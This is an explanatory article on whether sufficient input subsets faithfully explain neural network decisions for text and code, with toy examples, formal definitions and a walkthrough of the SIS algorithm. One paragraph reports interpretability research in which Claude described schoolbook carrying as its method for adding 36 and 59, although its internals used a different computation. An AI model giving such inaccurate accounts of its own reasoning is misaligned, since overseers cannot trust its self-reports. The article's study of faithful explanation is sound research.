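# Explaining a neural network's decision by a sufficient part of its input, and whether such explanations are faithful for text and code models

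## Explaining a decision by part of the input

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts over many examples. Networks sort film reviews into positive and negative, flag insecure functions in source code and recognise objects in photographs, often accurately, but nobody wrote down the rules they follow. Listing every arithmetic step behind one decision would be complete but useless to a human reader, as Camburu (2020) observes in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*. A shorter explanation points to a small part of the input that is enough, on its own, to produce the same decision. For a review that a network labels positive, that part might be a single word.

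People want such explanations in fields such as medicine and lending. Camburu describes neural networks that beat older methods by a wide margin at predicting which pneumonia patients would fare badly. The training data contained a misleading pattern: patients with a history of asthma died less often, because hospitals had treated them faster and more attentively. A doctor would need to know if a model relied on that pattern. In the United States, lenders who refuse credit must by law state their principal reasons, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues that those reasons have to match what the lender's model did. In both settings, an explanation that misrepresents the model can do more harm than none. Researchers disagree about whether a sufficient part of the input explains a decision faithfully, partly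 because they disagree about what such an explanation claims.

### Models, features and fragments

A trained model can be treated as a function *f* that takes an input *x* and returns a number *f*(*x*). A threshold turns the number into a decision, such as "label the review positive if *f*(*x*) is above 0". The input consists of separate features, such as the words of a review, the pixels of an image, or the statements or tokens of a program (tokens are the smallest pieces of code, such as names and brackets). Masking a feature means hiding it from the model, either by deleting it or by replacing it with a stand-in value. Keeping a chosen subset *S* of the features and masking the rest leaves a fragment, written *x*<sub>*S*</sub>. Anyone who can run the model on whole inputs can usually run it on fragments too, and observe *f*(*x*<sub>*S*</sub>).

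For example, suppose a model scores a review by adding 3 for "superb", 3 for "excellent", −1.5 for "dull" and 0 for any other word, then subtracting 1. It outputs "positive" when the total is above 0 and "negative" otherwise. The review "superb cast excellent plot" scores 3 + 0 + 3 + 0 − 1 = 5, so the output is positive. A masked word scores 0. Keeping only "superb" gives 3 − 1 = 2, which is still positive, while keeping only "cast" and "plot" gives −1, which is negative. "Dull" does not occur in this review, but its weight will matter once other words can replace the masked ones. Real networks do not give each word a fixed score, and the effect of one word can depend on all the others, so explaining a real network's decisions takes a systematic method.

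In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019) proposed explaining a single decision by a sufficient input subset, which is a smallest possible set of features whose actual values are enough for *f* to reach the decision threshold when all other features are masked. In the toy review, "superb" is such a set, and so is "excellent". Carter and colleagues also grouped the sets from many inputs to look for general principles behind the model's decisions. The method requires running the model but not seeing its weights, and they applied it to networks for text, images and DNA sequences. Other researchers have since defined sufficiency more strictly or more loosely, and their definitions differ in what replaces the masked features.

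A more familiar kind of explanation gives every feature a score. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), fits a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour near a single input and takes the scores from the simple model. Camburu illustrates the difference with the sentence "The movie was very good", which a model rates at four stars. A scoring method might credit "good" with 3 and "very" with 1, so that the scores add up to the rating. A subset explanation would only name the two words. It gives less detail about their relative weight, but it is a yes-or-no claim that anyone can test by running the model on those two words. The two kinds are easy to confuse because people often highlight the few features with the highest scores, but those features are not guaranteed to be enough for the decision.

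### Faithful and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected the field's mathematical definitions in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* and found papers using one term for different quantities and different terms for the same one; "fidelity", for instance, often means faithfulness. To show why the distinction between plausible and faithful matters, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that looks reasonable but is wrong about the model. This may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to suspect the explanation.

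An explanation can look absurd and still be faithful, so judging it by common sense can mislead. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes an image classifier of an older type, not a deep network, that recognised horses well on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. A heat map, which colours each region of an image by its importance to the decision, highlighted the lower left corner of some horse pictures, where a line of text named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag, and nobody had noticed. When the researchers cut the tag out, the classifier's support for "horse" dropped sharply. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari switched the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". A deep network trained for the same task barely reacted to the loss of the tag,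 and its heat map highlighted the horse and rider.

The opposite failure is harder to see because the heat map still looks reasonable. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, until nothing the networks had learned was left. A heat map that describes what a network learned should change substantially during this process. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM passed this test, but maps from two other popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed. The unchanged maps traced the outline of the object and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a routine that finds outlines in an image without a trained model.

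An explanation can also help its users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though every highlight would be false as a claim about what the model relied on.

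### Why there is usually no answer key

For most networks, there is no known correct explanation to compare a proposed one against. People cannot supply one, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, because if they understood the model well enough to say which explanation was right, they would not need the explanation. Human annotators can mark the words that ought to justify a label, but their marks record how a person would decide. Scoring an explanation by its agreement with these marks rewards plausibility, and it makes little sense when the model's answer is wrong and the goal is to find out why.

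A language model's own account of how it reached an answer is no substitute. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the internal computation of a version of the company's model Claude as it added 36 and 59. The study found two parallel computations, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Inspecting a model's internals can evidently expose a false account, but it does not yet provide a complete record against which to check explanations. Anthropic says its method captured only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts.

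Even when we know exactly how a model works, we may disagree about which words explain its decision. Camburu imagines a model that gives a review 0.9 if it contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. The sentence "The movie was good, it was actually nice" scores 0.7. On one view, only "nice" explains this score, because the rule about "nice" produced it. On another, "good" deserves some credit too, because without "nice" the score would fall only to 0.6. A common scoring method, which averages a word's effect over all combinations of the other words, gives "nice" 0.4 and "good" 0.3. Camburu regards both answers as legitimate and leaves the choice to the user.

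Researchers test faithfulness indirectly because, as Sun (2026) notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, nobody can observe the decision process directly. Sun adds that the available tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary from one task or model to another. For highlighted words, the usual tests keep or remove the highlighted part and check the prediction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) takes a broader approach and asks whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will be completely faithful, because anything shorter than the full computation leaves something out. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. That seems sensible, but the degree of faithfulness still has to be the degree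 to which some particular claim is true.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

Suppose someone explains a model's "positive" label on "superb cast excellent plot" by highlighting "superb". The highlight could mean that the word is sufficient, so the model would output "positive" from it alone. It could mean that the word is necessary, so the model would decide otherwise without it. Or it could mean that the model used the word in reaching its decision. Shanklin and colleagues note that one cannot tell from the selected features alone whether they are meant to show sufficiency or dependence, and they show that two standard measures, one for each reading, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

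In the toy model, "superb" alone scores 2, so the claim of sufficiency is true. The review without "superb" also scores 2, because of "excellent", so the claim of necessity is false. Yet the model did use "superb", which contributed 3 points to the total of 5.

Claims of sufficiency and necessity can be checked by running the model. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) calls a claim directly model-verifiable when the result of a query to the model decides whether the claim is true. Once the masking method is specified, one run on the fragment "superb" settles the claim of sufficiency, and one run on the review without "superb" settles the claim of necessity. No run of this kind can settle the claim of use, as a second program shows.

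This program reads a four-word review from right to left. It keeps a running total that starts at −1, uses the same word scores as before, and stops as soon as the unread words can no longer change the label. On the example it reads "plot" (total −1), "excellent" (2), and "cast" (still 2). Even if the one remaining word were "dull", which has the lowest score, the total would be 0.5, still above 0, so the program outputs "positive" without reading "superb". It gives the same label as the adding model on every four-word review and every fragment of one. "Superb" is sufficient for both programs, although only the adding model used it.

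Jacovi and Goldberg list, among the assumptions behind existing tests of faithfulness, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They leave open whether this holds, but it fails for these two programs, and a test that compares only labels cannot detect the difference in their reasoning. Inferring use from necessity is safer. If masking a word changes the label, the program must have read that word, because otherwise masking it would not have affected the run. This is less informative for a neural network, which typically includes every word in its computation. For a network, "use" has to mean something stronger than reading, and the field has no agreed definition.

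Readers of an explanation rarely distinguish between input that is sufficient for a decision and input that the model actually used. In a follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg call the demand for faithfulness "vague and incomplete". A highlight is a mask over the input, with a 1 for each selected word and a 0 for each other word, and people looking at it supply their own story about how the model arrived at its decision. Researchers can make the same mistake. Carter and colleagues define their subsets by sufficiency, but they also write that such a subset points to the information the model "uses to arrive at a decision". Their definition guarantees that the subset is sufficient, but the claim about what the model uses needs evidence.

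How much this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. The official interpretation of the American credit rules, which Shanklin and colleagues quote, requires the reasons for a refusal to describe the factors "actually considered or scored", that is, the factors used in the decision. An applicant who hopes to do better next time wants to know which changes would have led to approval, and a sufficient reason may not help with that. If the application contained two separate grounds for refusal, each enough alone, a notice naming one of them would correctly give a sufficient reason, but an applicant who fixed only that one would be refused again.

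## What counts as a sufficient subset

The claim that "superb" is enough for a positive label is not well defined until we specify what replaces the other three words. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) sorts existing methods by whether they fill the masked positions with one fixed value, random values, or every value in some allowed range. The same subset can be sufficient under one of these definitions but not under another.

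### The three definitions

In the formulas, *S* is again the kept part of the input *x*, and *S̄* is all the other features. The combined input (*x*<sub>*S*</sub>; *z*<sub>*S̄*</sub>) takes its values for *S* from *x* and its values for *S̄* from a second input *z* of the same length. The model gives each possible label *j* a score *f*(·)<sub>*j*</sub>, and "arg max" picks the label with the highest score. The toy review model has only one score, so it compares that score with a threshold instead.

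A subset *S* is baseline sufficient if the label stays the same when one fixed input *z*, the baseline, fills the gaps:

arg max<sub>*j*</sub> *f*(*x*<sub>*S*</sub>; *z*<sub>*S̄*</sub>)<sub>*j*</sub> = arg max<sub>*j*</sub> *f*(*x*)<sub>*j*</sub>

It is probabilistically sufficient if the label stays the same for most random fillings:

Pr<sub>*z*∼*D*</sub> [ arg max<sub>*j*</sub> *f*(*z*)<sub>*j*</sub> = arg max<sub>*j*</sub> *f*(*x*)<sub>*j*</sub> | *z*<sub>*S*</sub> = *x*<sub>*S*</sub> ] ≥ 1 − δ

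Here *D* is a probability distribution over inputs, and the condition after the vertical bar restricts it to inputs that agree with *x* on *S*. The number δ is the tolerated share of failures, so δ = 0.05 requires a success rate of at least 95%. Notation varies even within one research group. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (Bassan, Gur and colleagues, 2025) uses δ for the required success rate, so the same requirement is written δ = 0.95.

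Finally, *S* is robustly sufficient if the label stays the same for every allowed filling:

for all *z* with ‖*x* − *z*‖<sub>*p*</sub> ≤ ε: arg max<sub>*j*</sub> *f*(*x*<sub>*S*</sub>; *z*<sub>*S̄*</sub>)<sub>*j*</sub> = arg max<sub>*j*</sub> *f*(*x*)<sub>*j*</sub>

The expression ‖*x* − *z*‖<sub>*p*</sub> is a distance between the two inputs. With *p* = 2 it is the straight-line distance, and with *p* = ∞ it is the largest change to any single number in the input. The radius ε limits how far the fillings may differ from the original. Some researchers drop the radius and allow any value.

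In "superb cast excellent plot", "superb" is baseline sufficient because it scores 2 when the masked words count as 0. Suppose instead that each of the other three slots holds "dull" with probability 0.2 and a neutral word otherwise. The label stays positive with one "dull" (score 0.5) but not with two (score −1). The chance of at most one is 0.8³ + 3 × 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.896, which meets a threshold of 85% but not one of 95%. If all three slots may hold "dull", the score can fall to −2.5, so "superb" is not robustly sufficient. "Superb" and "excellent" together are robustly sufficient, because the score is still 2 with "dull" in both remaining slots.

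| Words kept | Score with the rest masked | Chance that the label holds | Lowest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 2 | 0.896 | −2.5 |
| superb, cast | 2 | 0.96 | −1 |
| superb, cast, plot | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| superb, excellent | 5 | 1 | 2 |

The two middle rows show that a sufficient subset can include words the model did not rely on. "Cast" has a weight of 0, but keeping it along with "superb" brings the subset above the 95% threshold, because "dull" can no longer replace "cast". Keeping "plot" as well makes the subset robustly sufficient.

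A robustly sufficient subset stays sufficient when features are added to it, since fewer features are left free to vary. The other two definitions lack this property. For example, the review "superb dull dull excellent" scores 2, and "superb" alone is baseline sufficient for its positive label. Adding both instances of "dull" to that subset gives a score of −1, so the larger subset is not baseline sufficient.

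### One fixed stand-in

Carter and colleagues mask a word by replacing its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the network, with the mean embedding of the whole vocabulary. They preferred this to sampling random words because sampling takes more runs and can give a different answer each time. To test the choice, they made 10,000 replacements of a random word in beer reviews, using either the mean embedding or a randomly drawn word, and recorded how the predicted rating changed. The average change was close to zero with both methods, and the spread was slightly narrower for the mean embedding (a standard deviation of 0.013 against 0.018). Deleting the word, or replacing it with a list of zeros or with the token that pads short texts, changed the predictions more. These results support using the mean embedding to replace one word, but they are weaker support for using it when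 only a fragment of the text is kept and nearly every word is replaced.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, tested heavier masking by hiding 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens, chosen at random, from two widely used language networks, BERT and RoBERTa. They compared how accurately the networks classified the text under several methods of hiding the same tokens, so any difference in accuracy came from the method. The two best methods were replacing a token with the special MASK token and leaving it in place but blocking the rest of the network from using it. On film reviews, BERT was up to 10.45 percentage points less accurate with zeros than with MASK, and RoBERTa was up to 4.72 points less accurate with deletion than with blocking. Filling the gaps with likely words and averaging the predictions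 was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, perhaps because the new words added evidence that affected the classification.

Each stand-in rests on an assumption about what the model treats as missing:

- Deletion assumes that the shorter text still means what the kept words meant in place. Deleting the middle of "not clever, just bad" leaves "not bad", which is praise.
- The MASK token assumes that the model has learned to treat it as a gap. BERT met it in its initial training, when it learned to guess hidden words, but usually not while learning to classify. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that a model trained with features hidden at random can learn to predict roughly as if it averaged over the likely values of the hidden features. In such a model, a single run with masks would summarise many fillings.
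- An average embedding assumes that the middle of the vocabulary is neutral, although no actual word need lie there.
- Sampled words are real words, but whoever samples them must choose a distribution.

*Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes a softer alternative to hiding whole words. The measure keeps each number in a word's embedding with a probability equal to the word's importance score. A word with a score of 0.7 keeps about 70% of its numbers, and the rest become zero. This changes the input less, but the measure evaluates a set of scores and doesn't test whether a particular subset is enough.

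Code makes the choice harder, because programs have a strict grammar and their parts refer to one another. Suppose a C function declares a small buffer called `buf` and then runs `strcpy(buf, input)`, which copies text without checking its length. Deleting a bracket stops the function from compiling, and deleting the declaration leaves `buf` undefined. Deleting a whole statement can preserve the grammar but change what the program does, so deletion is often not neutral. For example, removing a length check may make a function insecure, and a good vulnerability detector should then change its answer.

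Replacing a name with an unknown identifier keeps the grammar and hides the hint the name gives. This assumes that the new identifier carries no meaning for the model. If one placeholder replaces every name, the example turns into an instruction to copy a buffer onto itself. Giving each name its own placeholder avoids this but still reveals which uses belong to the same variable, information the model may have relied on.

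A baseline subset takes little compute to check, but whether it shows what the model relies on depends on the single value used for masked words. If a masked word in the toy model counted −1 instead of 0, "superb" alone would score −1 and would no longer be sufficient, although the model would treat "superb" the same as before. Bassan and colleagues note that testing several baselines reduces this dependence, but they consider it impractical in broader domains.

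A fixed stand-in also fails to explain a model's default answer. With every word masked, the toy model scores −1 and outputs "negative", so the empty subset is baseline sufficient for any review the model labels negative. Carter and colleagues' method returns nothing in such cases. They accept this because they mainly want to explain unusual decisions, but it would be a serious gap in lending. If a model refuses a blank application, the method can't explain any of its refusals.

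### Random fillings

Two years after LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, proposed explanations in the form of rules that almost always lead to the same prediction. A rule *A* is a set of conditions on the input, such as the presence of "not" and "bad", and *A*(*x*) = 1 means that *x* meets them all. The rule is an anchor for *x* if

E<sub>*D*(*z*|*A*)</sub> [ 1<sub>*f*(*x*) = *f*(*z*)</sub> ] ≥ τ and *A*(*x*) = 1

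The bracket equals 1 when the random input *z* gets the same prediction as *x* and 0 otherwise. The rule's precision is the average of this value over inputs that satisfy the rule, and it must be at least τ. Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95. For text, they replace the words outside the rule with random words of the same part of speech, favouring words with embeddings similar to those of the original words. In their example, "not" and "bad" are sufficient for the positive label of "This movie is not bad."

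There are too many possible fillings to run the model on all of them, so the method estimates the precision from samples. It accepts a rule when P(precision ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ. Here δ is the maximum allowed probability that the rule's precision is below τ, whereas in probabilistic sufficiency it is the maximum share of fillings that may change the label. Among the rules that qualify, the method prefers the one with the greatest coverage, which is the probability that a random input satisfies the rule.

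Such a rule also applies to other inputs, so people can use it to predict the model's output. In a study by Ribeiro and colleagues, 26 students saw either anchors or LIME scores and predicted the model's output on new cases, answering only when they felt very confident. After one anchor per task, 93% to 100% of their answers were right across four tasks, compared with 57.5% to 98.1% after one LIME explanation. This is good evidence that people understand where the rules apply, but weaker evidence about what the model relies on, as the two toy programs with identical labels showed.

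Whether a subset is sufficient also depends on the distribution used to fill in the hidden features. If "dull" fills each open slot with probability 0.1 instead of 0.2, the chance that keeping "superb" preserves the label rises from 0.896 to 0.972, which is above the 95% threshold. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) lists the choices in use. Some methods sample the hidden features from their distribution given the kept ones, others sample them from the data regardless of the kept ones, and others give every value the same probability.

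Fillings that fit the kept words look most like real inputs, but they can make a subset pass as sufficient when the model doesn't rely on it. Suppose a model gives "cast" no weight, but nearly every review containing "cast" also contains "superb" and hardly any contain "dull". Keeping only "cast" and filling the rest realistically would then almost always give a positive label, because the filling puts "superb" back. Fillings drawn without regard to the kept words mostly avoid this problem, but they produce stranger inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues call finding realistic fillings a challenge in some domains, and describe their own method for images, which pastes another picture over the hidden regions, as "quite unrealistic".

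### Every filling

Some counterexamples to a high-precision rule are ordinary inputs. In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) trained a small model to sort animals into classes and used Anchors to explain why it labelled a pit viper a reptile. The anchor was that the animal has no hair, milk, teeth or fins. A toad in the same dataset also fits that description, but the model labels it an amphibian. Ignatiev and colleagues then computed a subset of six features that guarantees the label "reptile" whatever the animal's other features: no feathers, no milk, no fins, no legs, a backbone and a tail.

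They repeated the check on five datasets with boosted trees, models that add up the outputs of many small decision trees. On two datasets, more than 99% of the anchors had at least one counterexample among all possible inputs, and on two others more than 80% did. An anchor fails this test if it has even one counterexample, so these figures do not mean that the anchors usually gave wrong predictions.

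*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) describes sufficient subsets using an existing idea from logic, abduction, which is the search for assumptions that would account for an observation. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), the observation *M* is the prediction, the background theory *R* is a logical formula that describes the model, and the candidate assumptions are the input's feature values. A set *X* of those values explains the prediction if it is consistent with *R* and if *R* and *X* together imply *M* (*R* ∪ *X* ⊨ *M*). An abductive explanation is such a set that is also subset-minimal, meaning that no proper subset of it meets these conditions.

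Ignatiev and colleagues give the simple example of a model that reads two whole numbers and outputs 1 if at least one is above zero, and 2 otherwise. On the input (3, 2) it outputs 1. Fixing the first number at 3 guarantees this output whatever the second number is, and fixing the second at 2 guarantees it whatever the first is, so each fixed value is a separate abductive explanation. A logic solver can prove these guarantees from the formula, which sampling could not do because it could never try every whole number.

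The same notion is also called a prime implicant, a term from logic for a set of conditions that guarantees a result but would no longer do so if any condition were dropped. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) recounts that Shih, Choi and Darwiche introduced such subsets in 2018 as "PI explanations". The name "sufficient reason" came later. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) treats all these names as equivalent. Bassan and colleagues use "sufficient reason" more broadly, for all three definitions, so readers can't tell from the term alone how strict a claim is.

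An input can have several sufficient reasons, and Darwiche and Hirth's *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) combines them into a "complete reason". In their example, a program admits Greg, who has poor grades but has passed the entrance exam, applied before and has work experience. The complete reason is that he passed the exam and either has applied before or has work experience. It contains two sufficient reasons, each pairing the exam with one of those last two facts.

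For text networks, it is usually too strict to require that a subset preserve the decision whatever replaces the other words. La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, found that often only the whole text would meet this requirement. For the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", this happened even when they let each embedding move by at most 0.1. They got shorter subsets by letting each masked word vary only within a box around the embeddings of its nearest neighbours. The box makes proofs easier, but it contains many points that match no word, so the guarantee also covers inputs that nobody could write. A subset may therefore include an extra word only because one of those inputs would otherwise change the decision.

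Even within these limits, many subsets that preserved the decision under most changes to the rest of the input did not preserve it under all of them. La Malfa and colleagues checked anchors for two kinds of network on film reviews and tweets. The anchors' average precision was between 0.971 and 0.996, but in each combination of network and dataset at most 12.5% of them were robust, and in one combination none were. La Malfa and colleagues point out that Anchors never came with such a guarantee.

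They also found words such as "film" and "and" in some of the robust subsets and took them as a sign of flaws in the weaker networks. That may be right, but the toy model can produce the same pattern without any flaw. In the review "superb cast and plot", the smallest robust subset consists of "superb" and any two of the neutral words, because filling two open slots with "dull" would change the label. Such a subset correctly shows that worse words in those slots could change the label, but not that the neutral words counted in the review's favour.

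As long as the features in a robust subset stay the same, no allowed change to the other features can alter the decision. La Malfa and colleagues use this to look for bias. If a robust subset exists that contains no personal names, no allowed change to the names alone can flip the label. For one review of the film *Frida*, no such subset existed, so changing the names could change the label. Neither a baseline subset nor an anchor can rule out that possibility.

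Sampling is a poor way to establish such a guarantee. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that, like the toy model, add up separate contributions from each feature. In one of its examples, the output stays positive at every sampled point when a single feature is fixed, but another feature's contribution dips far enough between those points to flip the output. Ruling out such a dip requires a verification program, which takes a lot of computation for most networks.

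A robust test is stricter when it allows larger changes to the masked inputs. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan and colleagues tested subsets that Anchors found for a network that classifies handwritten digits. When an attack program searched for the most damaging changes of at most 0.12 to each masked pixel, the network's label stayed the same for 97.5% of the subsets. It stayed the same for 91.1% when the masked pixels had random values, and for 16.1% when they were all zero. The test with small, targeted changes was therefore easier to pass than the test with large, random ones. The attack may also have missed some failures, so the true share of robust subsets could be lower than 97.5%.

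For film reviews, Anchors and the method of Carter and colleagues looked equally good when random words filled the gaps, but not when MASK tokens did. With random words, 89.1% of the Anchors subsets kept their label, as did 89.0% of the subsets from the other method. With MASK tokens, the figures were 39.6% and 97.9%.

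## Finding a small sufficient subset

The whole input is always sufficient for the model's decision, because keeping every feature leaves no gaps to fill and the label stays the same under all three definitions. But highlighting every word of a review would tell the reader nothing, so an explanation also has to be small. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) point out in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* that researchers usually assume smaller subsets make better explanations. A short highlight is easier to read, but its shortness is not evidence that the model relied on those words.

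### Three grades of minimality

A sufficient subset is 1-minimal if dropping any single feature makes it insufficient. It is subset-minimal if no smaller subset inside it is sufficient. It is smallest if no sufficient subset of the input has fewer features. Every smallest subset is subset-minimal, and every subset-minimal one is 1-minimal, but neither converse is true in general.

In "superb cast excellent plot", the robustly sufficient subset {superb, cast, plot} is also subset-minimal, because dropping either "cast" or "plot" from it lets the score fall to −1, and dropping "superb" lets it fall to −4. But {superb, excellent} is a smaller sufficient subset, and it leaves out "cast" and "plot", which have no weight in the model.

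Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *FAME* with three numerical features. Fixing the first feature guarantees the label, and so does fixing the second and third together, although neither of those two is enough alone. They call both subsets "minimal" and only the single feature "minimum". Other papers call the smallest subset "cardinally minimal", so a claim that an explanation is minimal can mean either that no feature can be removed from it or that no smaller subset is sufficient.

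### When dropping one feature at a time fails

Sufficiency is monotone if adding features to a sufficient subset never makes it insufficient. Robust sufficiency is monotone, so its subset-minimal answers are easy to recognise. Suppose a subset *S* contains a smaller robustly sufficient subset. Adding all but one of the other features in *S* to the smaller subset keeps it sufficient, so that one feature can be removed from *S* without losing sufficiency. A 1-minimal subset has no such feature, so in the robust case it must also be subset-minimal.

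Baseline sufficiency is not monotone, so this argument fails for it. If {*a*} and {*a*, *b*, *c*} are sufficient but no pair is, the triple is 1-minimal even though *a* alone is sufficient. A sentiment model could behave this way on "brilliant, hardly flawed" when masking deletes words. It might label "brilliant" and the full phrase positive, but not "brilliant, hardly" (which sounds sarcastic), "brilliant, flawed" (mixed) or "hardly flawed" (faint praise). A search that removes one word at a time and must keep the label positive at every step would keep all three words.

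This failure can't happen with the toy model, because it adds up separate word scores. If dropping any one word makes a subset insufficient, each word in it must have a positive score, and dropping several would lower the total even more. The failure can happen only when words change one another's effect, as "hardly" does.

For random fillings, monotonicity concerns the probability *v*(*S*) that the label holds when the features in *S* keep their values:

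*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) ≥ *v*(*S*) for every subset *S* and feature *i*

The toy model violates this condition on "superb dull dull excellent". If "dull" again fills each open slot with probability 0.2, keeping only "superb" preserves the positive label with probability 0.896. Keeping one "dull" as well lowers the probability to 0.64, and keeping both lowers it to 0, although the full review is positive.

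Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) prove in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that deleting features one by one does not always reach a subset-minimal answer when the fillings are random. They also prove that no fast method can find such an answer for every neural network, even when the fillings come from a fixed dataset, unless P = NP. Few computer scientists believe that P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve.

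Their positive result is for explanations of a model's behaviour across all inputs. A single set of feature positions must preserve the label with high probability, averaged over many inputs. Adding positions never lowers this average, so deleting them one by one does reach a subset-minimal answer, and does so quickly if the inputs come from a fixed dataset. The approach suits a table of loan applications in which the third column is always income. It offers little for free text, because the third word plays no consistent role across reviews.

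### The sufficient input subsets algorithm

Carter and colleagues search for baseline sufficient subsets of a single input. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Start with all the features. Try masking each remaining feature in turn, and mask the one whose loss leaves the highest score. Continue until every feature is masked, and record the order.
2. Restore the features in reverse order, beginning with the last one masked, until the score reaches the decision threshold. The restored features form a sufficient subset.
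3. Mask that subset for good and repeat the first two steps on the remaining features. Stop when those features no longer reach the threshold together.

The first pass over the toy review runs as follows, with ties going to the leftmost word.

| Words still kept | Score if the algorithm masks each one | Word it masks |
|---|---|---|
| superb, cast, excellent, plot | 2, 5, 2, 5 | cast |
| superb, excellent, plot | 2, 2, 5 | plot |
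| superb, excellent | 2, 2 | superb |
| excellent | −1 | excellent |

Restoring "excellent" brings the score back to 2, so {excellent} is the first subset. The other three words still score 2, so the algorithm makes a second pass over them and finds {superb}. The remaining words, "cast" and "plot", score −1, so the search ends. The algorithm returns two subsets because the review contains two words that would each support the label alone.

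Carter and colleagues prove that every subset the algorithm returns is 1-minimal, meaning that masking any one of its features drops the score below the threshold. They also prove that no smaller fragment tried in the same pass reached the threshold. The first result holds because, when the pass went below the size of the returned subset, it masked the feature whose loss lowered the score least, and the score still fell below the threshold. Masking any other feature would have lowered it at least as much. A feature that has no effect on the model's output can therefore never appear in a returned subset.

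The other guarantee is that masking all the returned subsets together changes the decision, unless they cover the whole input.

Neither guarantee implies that a subset is subset-minimal, let alone smallest. On "brilliant, hardly flawed", the result depends on which pair of words scores highest. If it is "brilliant, flawed", the algorithm then tries "brilliant" alone and returns that single word. If it is "hardly flawed", the algorithm has already masked "brilliant" and returns all three words.

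The algorithm masks everything before rebuilding because the network's probability can recover from such dips. In an example from Carter and colleagues, the probability of "9" for a handwritten 9 fell below the threshold of 0.7 as the algorithm masked pixels, then later rose above it again. Stopping at the first fall would have given a much larger subset than the full pass found.

The algorithm gives exact results for some simple models. If the score is an increasing function of a weighted sum, as in the toy model, it finds a smallest subset, consisting of the features that contribute most. If the score is the highest output of several detectors, each of which takes a separate part of the input and reaches the threshold only when given that whole part, the algorithm returns each part as its own subset. If the score is the lowest output instead, every detector has to reach the threshold, so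 the algorithm returns one subset containing all the parts.

Building a subset up from nothing would take less computation when the sufficient subset is small, but it works less well when words matter only in combination. If a model responds to "not bad" but to neither word alone, neither word stands out at the first step. Starting from the full input and masking words keeps the two together until late in the search.

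A pass over *p* features takes *p*(*p* + 1)/2 trial runs, which is 10 for the toy review and 20,100 for a 200-word review. Finding *k* subsets takes on the order of *p*²*k* runs. A graphics processor can try all the candidates in a round at once, which leaves about *pk* rounds to run in sequence. Delta debugging, a technique from software testing, saves runs by trying to discard whole blocks of features.

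### What the algorithm found in reviews

Carter and colleagues trained an LSTM, a network that processes text word by word, to predict ratings from beer reviews. For aroma, they used 70,000 training reviews with ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. They counted predictions of at least 0.85 as positive and those of at most 0.45 as negative. They then took a separate set of 994 reviews and ran the algorithm on those with positive or negative predictions. For most of these reviews, it found only one or two subsets.

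For comparison, they ranked the words by importance with three other methods, then restored the words in that order until the prediction reached the threshold. One method masked each word once and recorded the change in the prediction. The others were LIME and integrated gradients, which scores features by how the output responds as the input moves from a baseline to its actual values.

| Source of the word order | Median share of the text kept | Largest share |
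|---|---|---|
| Sufficient input subsets | 3.9% | 17.3% |
| Masking each word once | 5.1% | 18.3% |
| LIME | 7.2% | 84.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 7.7% | 89.7% |

When the other methods were limited to the number of words the algorithm had kept, their selections often fell well below the threshold. This confirms that the highest-scoring words are not always sufficient. The comparison is less useful for ranking the methods, because the algorithm searches directly for short sufficient subsets and the others were designed for other purposes. Masking each word once came fairly close with far fewer runs.

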